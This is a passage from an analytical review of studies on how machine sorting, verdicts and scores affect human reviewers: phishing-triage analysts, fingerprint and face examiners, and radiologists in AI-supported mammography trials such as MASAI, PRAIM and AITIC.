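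Other remedies change people's motivation to search or their beliefs about how common targets are. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the same for the two methods in its title. Caruso and colleagues describe one version of false feedback, in which researchers told people they had missed targets in pictures that contained none. This makes targets seem more common than they are. An employer could hardly do this for long, because analysts who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust later reports of real misses.

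Inserting test cases raises the base rate without deceiving reviewers. Chen and Howe compared this method with double screening, as practised by an Australian breast-screening service, where two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. With inserted cases, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the base rate from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the extra images and gave feedback only on those. Workload was about equal under the two methods, and they expected a higher d′ with inserted cases.

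Chen and Howe did not find convincing evidence that inserted cases improved readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). In the first experiment, a search for Ts that resembled Ls, inserted cases probably increased both hits and false alarms, with weak evidence for a better d′. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably increased again, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and d′ was no better than under double screening. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, mostly students, but the second result is what one would expect if inserted cases merely lower the threshold for reporting a target.

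Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An increase from about 7% to 20% means about 130 more false alarms for every 1,000 harmless cases. In cancer screening, each one means a frightened patient and further tests. In a security centre, it might mean a two-minute phone call, and a manager could reasonably accept 130 of those to catch one more serious intrusion. Even if inserted cases never improve d′, they can be used for quality control. Evans and colleagues proposed making them routine for this purpose, because a reader's hit rate on planted signals can be measured directly, while most of the real signals the reader misses are never discovered.

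## Experiments with machine-ordered lists

In the experiments described so far, a machine sometimes marked the items but never sorted them. When a machine sorts the list, reviewers see the most likely signals first and then a long run of items that are nearly all harmless. They usually also see the machine's verdict or score beside each item, and someone has to decide how long the list should be. Experiments on phishing emails, fingerprints and faces have begun to separate the effects of these changes.

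### A sorted phishing queue

Employees of large companies report suspicious emails to a security team, where an analyst decides whether each one is malicious. Microsoft has built an AI agent to triage these reports. It gives each email a verdict and a short explanation, and closes the reports of emails it judges harmless so analysts read only the rest. Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested the agent in a randomised trial with 167 security analysts from outside the company, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

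Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 received them in random order, with no mention of AI. Everyone else received the five emails that the agent had labeled malicious first, followed by the 20 it had labeled harmless. Of these analysts, 56 also saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, while 59 saw no sign that a machine had produced the order. All the analysts worked from screenshots, text files and lists of links, and could earn up to $85 for speed and accuracy.

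The agent had made no mistakes on the 82 harmless and 11 malicious emails Bono collected, so he added some. To create a missed attack, he changed a malicious email's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a harmless message of the same type. A fake Microsoft 365 notice, for example, received the explanation for a genuine one. He also labeled some harmless emails "malicious". Every queue held five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. The agent appeared to have caught four of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged one of the harmless ones. Its recall and precision were therefore both 0.80, close to what Microsoft had measured on larger samples. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

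The agent's largest effect was on speed. On the emails as collected, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With 20% malicious emails and the planted mistakes, they found 3.1 times as many. However, all the analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the gain by counting only the flagged ones for the group with verdicts. He attributes 83% of the gain to prioritisation, which here means dropping the cleared emails, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The effect of prioritisation is large because only about one reported email in eight was malicious, and a perfect agent leaves only those. Over the whole queue, analysts who saw the sorted order and the verdicts saved 11% of their time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

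The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent never errs, and the evidence for that is that it caught all 11 malicious emails. An agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Bono's claim that analysts became 77% more accurate rests on the same assumption. He measured accuracy by the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. When the agent had a more realistic precision and recall of 0.80, the analysts' F1 score still rose by 48%, because their precision doubled from 0.42 to 0.88, although their recall fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

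### Misses after a wrong verdict

Bono compared the control group with the analysts who saw the verdicts, separately for each kind of email:

| | Verdicts shown | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but cleared by the agent: share missed | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious and flagged by the agent: share missed | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless and cleared by the agent: share wrongly flagged | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, but flagged by the agent: share wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

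When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict (about 26 of 56) missed the email too, compared with 17% of the controls (about nine of 52). Each analyst had only one such email. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points.

The two groups did not differ significantly on emails the agent had flagged. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst had only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The measured difference was six points, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 points fewer to 25 points more.

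The agent's verdict, like a low rank, was evidence about whether an email was malicious, and the analysts knew how reliable it was. One in five emails in the whole queue was malicious, compared with one in 20 of those the agent had cleared. Even an ideal reviewer who saw the verdicts would therefore have missed more of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, so the 46% is not in itself proof of automation bias.

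Under signal detection theory, the analysts with verdicts followed them less than an ideal reviewer would have. The control group's error rates on the cleared emails correspond to a d′ of about 1.3, and those of the analysts with verdicts to about 1.2, so both groups could tell malicious emails from harmless ones about equally well. The analysts with verdicts had a higher threshold for calling an email malicious, by about 0.7 standard deviations. When the odds that an email is harmless rise from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, the best threshold rises by (ln 19 − ln 4)/1.3, or about 1.2 standard deviations. Analysts who had raised the control group's threshold by that full amount would have missed about 58% of the wrongly cleared emails.

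The model assumes, among other things, that the bell curves have equal width and that the malicious emails the machine misses are no harder for people to spot than the others. The second assumption often fails in practice, but it holds here. Bono made the planted misses from emails the agent had recognised, so they should be no harder to spot, and the control group missed the two kinds at nearly the same rate. But for a manager who wants analysts to catch the machine's mistakes, an analyst who takes its verdict into account, even correctly, is a weaker check than one who has not seen it.

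### Hiding what the machine has cleared

Bono takes the 46% as a reason not to show analysts cleared emails at all. He argues that analysts are likely to agree with the agent about these emails anyway, so reading them takes time and adds little protection. His figures can be used to test this argument.

If the machine's recall is 0.80, analysts who read only the flagged emails recognise 88% of the malicious ones among them, so end-to-end recall is 0.80 × 0.88, or 0.70. If they also read the cleared emails with the machine's verdict in view, they recognise 54% of the malicious emails it missed, which adds 0.20 × 0.54 for a total of 0.81. If they matched the control group's 83% on the cleared emails, the total would be about 0.87.

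| End-to-end recall | Machine recall 0.80 | Machine recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared emails hidden | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Cleared emails read, verdict shown | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Cleared emails read at the control group's rate | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Cleared emails read per extra malicious email found, verdict shown | 37 | 141 |

At a machine recall of 0.80, hiding the emails the agent clears lets through about 11 more of every 100 malicious emails than showing them with the agent's verdict, because analysts who see the agent's mistakes still catch 54% of them. At a recall of 0.95, the agent misses only five in 100, so hiding the cleared emails lets through only about three more.

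Reviewing the cleared emails takes a lot of work for few extra catches, though. At the trial's rates, reviewers checking 100 reported emails would find 14 malicious ones among the 20 flagged emails. Among the 80 cleared emails, they would find two more and raise about 11 false alarms. A team with other work might reasonably review only the flagged emails, but at a company that receives 1,000 reports a week, 200 of them malicious, it would close 40 malicious emails a week without looking at them.

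Hiding also needs a better machine than the one in the trial to do as well as having no agent. The control group found 79% of the malicious emails, which a shortened queue matches only when machine recall reaches 0.79/0.88, or about 0.90. Bono's case is therefore weak at the recall Microsoft measured and becomes strong somewhere above 0.90. It is also strong at a lower recall if the company would otherwise leave most of the reports unread.

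Two considerations favour Bono. Real machine misses are probably harder for people to catch than planted ones, because an email that looks harmless to the agent may look harmless to an analyst too. The experiments on rare signals also suggest that analysts would miss more if they spent their days on a pile in which only one email in 20 was malicious. So 0.87 probably overestimates how well analysts would do if they read the cleared emails carefully.

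Bono goes too far, however, when he says that the gain in speed involves no loss of protection. At a machine recall of 0.80, mean recall before adjustment was 0.70 with the shortened queue and 0.79 without it. First-year analysts did better at this task than their seniors, and the group with verdicts had the fewest of them, so Bono adjusted for experience. The estimated loss was then four points (p = 0.497), which is larger than the three-point margin he had given as an example of acceptable recall. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about eight, so the result does not show that recall was the same.

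The trial has other limits. Bono, an employee of the vendor, ran it on the vendor's product and emails. A fifth of the emails were malicious, compared with about 12% of the sample he drew from real reports and a far smaller share in many other queues. Bono replies that he measured speed separately for each kind of email, so the mix should not matter unless it changes what the control group expects. A much lower share of malicious emails very likely would change those expectations. The trial's 25 emails were also too few for an analyst to get bored, or to stop checking after months of correct verdicts.

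Bono used the analysts who got the sorted queue without knowing it was sorted only to divide up the gain in speed. Their miss rates would be the most useful addition to the results. The wrongly cleared email always came after the flagged ones, so analysts who saw verdicts met it in a run of harmless emails and under a "not malicious" label. A miss rate of about 46% in the unaware group as well would mean that the order caused the extra misses, while a rate of about 17% would mean that the label did.

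### Position in the list

Studies of fingerprint examiners provide better evidence on the effect of list position. Police can search a crime-scene print against millions of prints on file with an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which returns a ranked list of candidates with a score for each. An examiner compares the candidates with the print and decides whether any match. The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 drew attention to false matches, but missed matches also matter. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023), a review, warns that an offender whom a search fails to identify may commit more crimes.

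Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 qualified examiners 160 crime-scene prints each, with lists of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, which Dror and Wertheim placed at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. Different examiners judged the same pair of prints at different positions. The examiners thought they were doing routine casework, which is a strength of the study because people who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than usual.

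The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They missed 26.2% when the match was at the top of the list, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% at the bottom. These differences were not statistically significant.

Examiners spent the most time on the candidate at the top of the list, and short comparisons were much more likely to end in a miss. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match further down the list than one at the top. Dror and Wertheim conclude that ranking leads to more missed identifications because examiners spend less time on lower candidates, but the overall miss rates give this conclusion little support. Examiners also chose how long to look, and they may have decided quickly because a print was too poor to be worth more time. Dror and Wertheim caution that the link between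 time and error need not be causal.

The ranking may have had a greater effect on false matches. There were 49 in 55,200 comparisons, mostly on the top two candidates. Dror and Wertheim attribute 37 of these to possible slips, such as double clicks, but the other 12 were also concentrated at the top. However, wrong candidates near the top also look most like the crime-scene print, so similarity alone could produce this pattern. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong candidate near the top when the true match was further down. This does not rule out similarity as the explanation, since an examiner who fails to recognise the true match can still mistake a similar print for it.

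The examiners may have missed fewer matches at the bottom of the list because they had to record a decision on every candidate, even after finding a match. Some fingerprint offices let examiners stop at the first identification. When people can stop early, the ranking determines which candidates they review at all, and an experiment in which everyone reads to the end cannot measure that effect.

### Lookalikes and long lists

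Face recognition systems produce similar lists, which passport offices use to check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) took real Australian passport photographs and, for each, had commercial software pick the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Reviewers saw the eight faces in random order and had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

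Untrained participants judged 47.6% of the lists correctly. Passport staff who checked such lists as part of their normal work did no better, at 48.1%, and those with more years in the job were no more accurate than newcomers. Seven specialist examiners judged 69.1% correctly. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without identifying any applicants. The specialists did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say the applicant was absent.

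In a benchmark test, the same software had put the right face among its top eight in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues suggest halving such scores to estimate how well the software and its users perform together. This is only a rough guide, because the 50% they use includes correct answers on lists without a match and so is not a reviewer hit rate. The hit rate is probably lower at a real passport office, where perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent and reviewers hardly ever see a match.

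The study also bears on whether a good ranking makes signals harder to recognise. In an older experiment with line-ups of ten faces, people made errors about 30% of the time. In White's study, the adults' passport photographs were almost ten years apart on average, and ageing makes it harder to recognise someone who is in the list. But earlier work had found that ageing makes no difference when the person is absent, and White's participants made many errors on those lists too. White and colleagues think that software searching millions of faces finds more convincing lookalikes than people can find in a small collection. More convincing lookalikes would lower d′, and a fall in d′ threatened to cancel the benefit of triage in the invented pile of 100,000 items. The two experiments used different photographs and different people, so comparing them cannot show how large the fall is.

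Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to fewer hits and more false alarms than shorter lists, among both inexperienced and experienced reviewers. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who had not found the face seemed to resort to guessing. Dror and Wertheim found no difference in misses between lists of 10 and 20 fingerprints, but that is a much smaller change in length, and their examiners had to judge every candidate separately.

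A longer list may still be worthwhile because it raises machine recall. Suppose that going from 10 candidates to 100 raises machine recall from 0.90 to 0.97. If reviewers recognise 70% of the matches in the short list, they need to recognise at least 65% in the long one to keep end-to-end recall from falling. An agency that sets list length by machine recall alone will tend to make its lists too long.

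### Verdicts and scores

Other experiments have changed the machine's verdict but not the items. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels, while the rest saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", which was presented as the decision of a computer or of another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

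The labels moved people's ratings by about one step on the scale. They did not reduce people's ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, so the volunteers were apparently still looking at the faces but using a different threshold. This agrees with the calculation from Bono's figures. Fysh and Bindemann explained a similar experiment differently in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, where correct labels made people more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate. They suspected that labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard's volunteers trusted computers more than they trusted other people to identify a face, but the labels affected them equally whether they were told the source was a computer or a person.

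A numerical score seems to have less influence than a verdict in words. In two further experiments, Dror and Wertheim stretched or compressed the range of AFIS scores and found no overall effect on misses. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three possible matches, which were randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On average, people rated the face with the highest score most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But when they had to identify the robber, they chose the three faces about equally often.

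That experiment cannot separate the effect of score from that of position, because the first face always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84. It also could not measure misses, since the robber was in none of the lists. In a companion task, Stewart and Kukucka gave people biographical details instead of scores, and 51% of those who picked someone chose the man who supposedly had a record of similar crimes. A written explanation, like those from the phishing agent, might therefore sway people more than a number does. But the two tasks also used faces of different races, which Stewart and Kukucka consider another possible reason for the difference.

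Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people matched faces better with help from a simulated face recognition system than without it, but never as well as the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions. They also failed to correct many of its mistakes, even when it erred only on pairs that people normally judge correctly more than 89% of the time. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that advice from such systems can help people notice rare mismatches, such as a traveller with someone else's passport, but can also bias them.

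### Shuffling the list

Removing the scores and putting the candidates in random order could keep rank and score from biasing reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka did not test this approach, but they describe it as the most cautious one for face recognition searches and report that some fingerprint examiners also favour it.

Dror and Wertheim ran two further experiments that come closer to testing the effect of list order. In some lists, they put a random candidate beside each rank and score, so the ranking was meaningless. In one experiment, examiners missed 24.8% of the true matches overall, and the odds of a miss were almost 50% higher in the reordered lists. In the other, examiners missed 15.6%, and reordering made no difference.

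The examiners did not know that the order was random, so those who trusted the ranking had a reason to dismiss a true match that appeared low on the list with a low score. They would not have had that reason if they had known the list was shuffled. The experiments therefore measure the harm done by a bad ranking more than the effect of having no ranking. Dror and Wertheim thought it "far from clear" that random order was warranted, because a good ranking also helps examiners decide where to spend their time.

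Shuffling a security queue is safe only above the cut-off, and only if someone reads everything there. A team that reads half of a shuffled list leaves half of the signals unread on average, while a good ranking would have put most of them in the half the team read. Random order also doesn't make lookalikes easier to tell apart. White's participants saw their candidates in random order and still got more than half of the lists wrong.

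### Judging before seeing the score

As a less drastic alternative to shuffling, Stewart and Kukucka suggest keeping the ranking in the background and hiding the verdict until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer can then change the answer, but the original stays on file. They point out that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but would show when the machine's verdict had changed a reviewer's mind.

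In a similar experiment by Kunar with mammograms, answering before seeing the computer's marks did not clearly help participants find the cancers that the computer had left unmarked. An analyst who answers first and then sees "not malicious" may likewise abandon a correct answer.

The reviewer and the machine can also judge separately and have their answers combined by a fixed rule, so that the reviewer never sees the machine's answer. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports a test in which the combined answers of one face examiner and the leading algorithm were perfectly accurate, better than either alone. Carragher and Hancock's participants, who saw the algorithm's answer, did worse than the algorithm. The people and the faces differed between the two studies, and one perfect score could be partly luck. But the contrast makes sense, because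 a second reader who has seen the first reader's answer is more likely to repeat any mistake in it.

If analysts had to judge every email before using the machine's verdict, they would have to read them all, which would defeat the purpose of triage. They could judge only the flagged emails first, but in Bono's trial the verdicts made no clear difference to how well analysts judged those. The verdicts made analysts worse at judging the cleared emails, which triage is meant to spare them from reading. A team could, however, mix a small random sample of cleared emails into the queue without labels. At the trial's rates, 100 such emails would include five malicious ones. Analysts who judged them as well as the control group did would find about four, compared with fewer than three if they could see the verdicts.

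## Trials and reader studies in breast cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, researchers can count many of the cases that reviewers miss, which nobody can do in most real alert queues. A cancer that radiologists overlook on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, often keeps growing until the woman or her doctor finds it. Her diagnosis then enters a cancer registry, and researchers can match it with the images in which radiologists saw nothing. The work also resembles alert review because radiologists read hundreds of mammograms a week and find cancer in about six women per thousand.

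### Cancers that surface between screenings

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines an *interval cancer* as a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. If interval cancers rise after a change in how radiologists read mammograms, the radiologists may be missing more cancers.

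However, some interval cancers were not visible when the woman was screened. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and none in the other 82. In a similar review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed eight (17%) as clear misses, 19 (41%) as showing no sign of cancer, and the rest as showing slight signs. Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer notice faint signs more easily, so these figures may overstate how many cancers a careful reader would have caught.

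Counts of interval cancers also exclude slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss in one screening round and find in the next. The number of misses in a study therefore depends on how long the researchers follow people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The radiologists who first read the mammograms had recognised only 44% of the cancers found in that time, a figure that would have been higher with a shorter follow-up.

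### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every woman's images, and the second can see the first one's assessment. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this routine or AI-supported reading.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain the procedure. Commercial software called Transpara gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. They could see the score in every case. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images without the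 marks. It flagged the riskiest 1% separately, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. (Screening programmes call this a "recall", which has nothing to do with machine recall.)

MASAI varied how much scrutiny each image received, but a person still read every image. Its results therefore cannot show what happens when items scoring below a cut-off go unread.

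Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers among high-scored images because they knew cancer was common there, and to raise fewer false alarms among low-scored ones because they knew it was rare. In other words, they wanted the scores to shift the radiologists' decision threshold. The base rates did differ enormously, as an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women showed:

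| Risk score (AI group) | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% or so of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. This explains how MASAI could drop the second reader for everyone else. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader adds about 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, and most of those extra cancers are probably in images that two people still read.

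Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found in the full trial, and Gommers and colleagues added the interval cancers a year later:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
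| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| End-to-end recall ("sensitivity") | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The small rise in women called back could be due to chance.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more of these cancers than double reading. Such a limit is called a *non-inferiority margin*, and a new method passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the double-reading rate was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

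A 20% margin for all interval cancers also allows a much larger percentage rise in visible misses, the cancers that radiologists could have seen at screening. If these were only about 30% of interval cancers, as in the Swiss review, then the control group's 93 included about 28. An 18% rise in all interval cancers would be about 17 more cases. If all of these were visible misses, their number would have risen by about 60%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the extra cancers found at screening make it unlikely, but the interval cancer count alone does not rule it out.

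The improvement in end-to-end recall is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The reported rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the totals are about 420 and 355 cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but radiologists in the AI group found 76 more at screening, and only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards.

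Most of the other 65 are presumably cancers that the control group also had but that went undetected. Some of those will be found at the next screening round, so finding them earlier is a benefit. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those women would only harm them. This is called *overdiagnosis*, and it is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Radiologists found more in situ cancers with AI support than without (68 against 45), but they also found more invasive cancers (270 against 217). About half of the extra in situ cancers were of the highest grade, and none were of the lowest. Overdiagnosis is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference. An audit team could face a similar question if a new tool doubled the number of irregular entries the team found and most of the new ones were minor.

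### A "normal" label and a safety net

PRAIM, a German study, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists independently read each woman's images, and each could choose for each woman whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one radiologist used it. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

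The software tagged 57% of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the 1.5% it scored as most suspicious, it showed no warning unless a radiologist judged the examination harmless. A "safety net" alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but 204 is best read as an upper limit, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

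After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women in the AI group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment.

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, where they could see them one after another, and then switched to their old viewer for the rest. The old viewer had better tools for difficult images, and its annotations were easier to share with colleagues. Switching viewers left the control group with more of the suspicious images. The researchers learned of the habit while collecting data and changed their analysis plan to give more weight to comparisons between examinations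 that were about equally likely to end up in either group. They judged this likelihood by which radiologists read the examinations and whether the software had tagged them normal.

This adjustment is reasonable, and the result held up under several alternative methods, but adjustment cannot fully replace random assignment. If a radiologist opened an image tagged "normal", noticed something odd and switched to the other viewer, the woman would have ended up in the control group for a reason the adjustment did not include.

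PRAIM also shows how a label changes reading time. Although no rule required them to hurry, radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds on untagged ones, and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert.

### When nobody reads the low-scored images

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations. Even without those 20 cancers, the adjusted detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 57% less reading and 15% fewer women called back.

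This calculation is weak because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found. In a much larger Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, researchers ran a different program on old images with known outcomes. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%), but 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which surfaced later (34.5%). With a cut-off at that point, the program's recall would be 98% for the cancers found at screening, but 91% when interval cancers are included.

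Many of those 625 cancers were probably invisible at the time, so reading the images would not have found all of them. But an organisation that tests a triage system against its own past catches will get something like the 98% figure. Software updates may not help much with interval cancers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a newer version of one program gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

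OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* summarises AITIC, a Spanish trial published in March 2026 that came closer to testing a real cut-off. Researchers in Córdoba processed the images of 31,301 women in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara classified the 19,917 examinations it scored 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with its help.

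The standard strategy found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228. Both strategies found 174 of the same cancers, so together they found 252. Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in images left unread and 13 were in images that two radiologists had read with AI support.

These counts allow the calculation from the invented pile of 100,000 items to be repeated with real data. The machine kept 241 of the 252 known cancers above the cut-off, for a machine recall of 0.956. With AI support, radiologists recognised 228 of those 241, a hit rate of 0.946. Without it, they had recognised 187 of the same 241, or 0.776. The gain inside the list far outweighed the 11 cancers lost below the cut-off:

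0.956 × 0.946 ≈ 0.905, compared with 198/252 ≈ 0.786 for standard reading

Radiologists could have achieved part of this gain by calling back more women. They called back 5.5% instead of 4.8%, or about 220 extra women for 30 extra cancers. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this rise stayed within the trial's non-inferiority limit, but OncoDaily states that it did not, and a relative rise of nearly 15% exceeds the 5% margin. The bell-curve model suggests that a lower threshold alone, with the same number of false positives as the AI strategy, would have found only about five more cancers than standard reading did. The rest must have come from something else, such as the machine's marks or the closer attention that a shorter list allows.

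In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. The 11 include only cancers in the images left unread, while the 54 include all the cancers that standard reading missed and the AI strategy found. The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company adds that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving images unread.

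No woman in AITIC depended on the machine alone either, because two radiologists read all 19,917 low-scored examinations for the standard strategy, which is how the researchers know about the 11 cancers. But they cannot know how many cancers both strategies missed, and the paired design did not allow them to compare interval cancers. All the hit rates above are therefore too high and would fall if later diagnoses were added.

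The rate of cancer among unread examinations also differed by type of image. Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in women screened by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. On the reported workload figures, there was about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 unread ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, and the difference may only reflect radiologists seeing more cancers with tomosynthesis. Even so, an organisation that measured misses among unread items of one kind could badly underestimate the misses among another.

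### When the machine's rating is wrong

These results seem to conflict with experiments in which wrong machine output misled radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

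| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to Inside Precision Medicine, still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Experience mattered much less when the suggestion was right.

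The drop from about 80% to 20% exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right ones, so some of the drop reflects help from the right suggestions. An incorrect BI-RADS rating is also not always a missed cancer. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which would lead to needless tests. The supposed system was also wrong on 30% of the test images, just after its early suggestions had all been correct and given the radiologists reason to trust it. Still, the size of the effect leaves little doubt that wrong suggestions led radiologists away from correct ratings, and some of these radiologists had read mammograms for many years, unlike the students in Kunar's experiments.

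Lång and colleagues describe a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of what happened when clinics introduced an earlier generation of computer-aided detection software. With the software, radiologists found 34% more in situ cancers (1.57 per 1,000 mammograms instead of 1.17, a difference that could be due to chance) but did not find more invasive cancers. Other studies found that the software increased false positives and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening "could ultimately not be justified".

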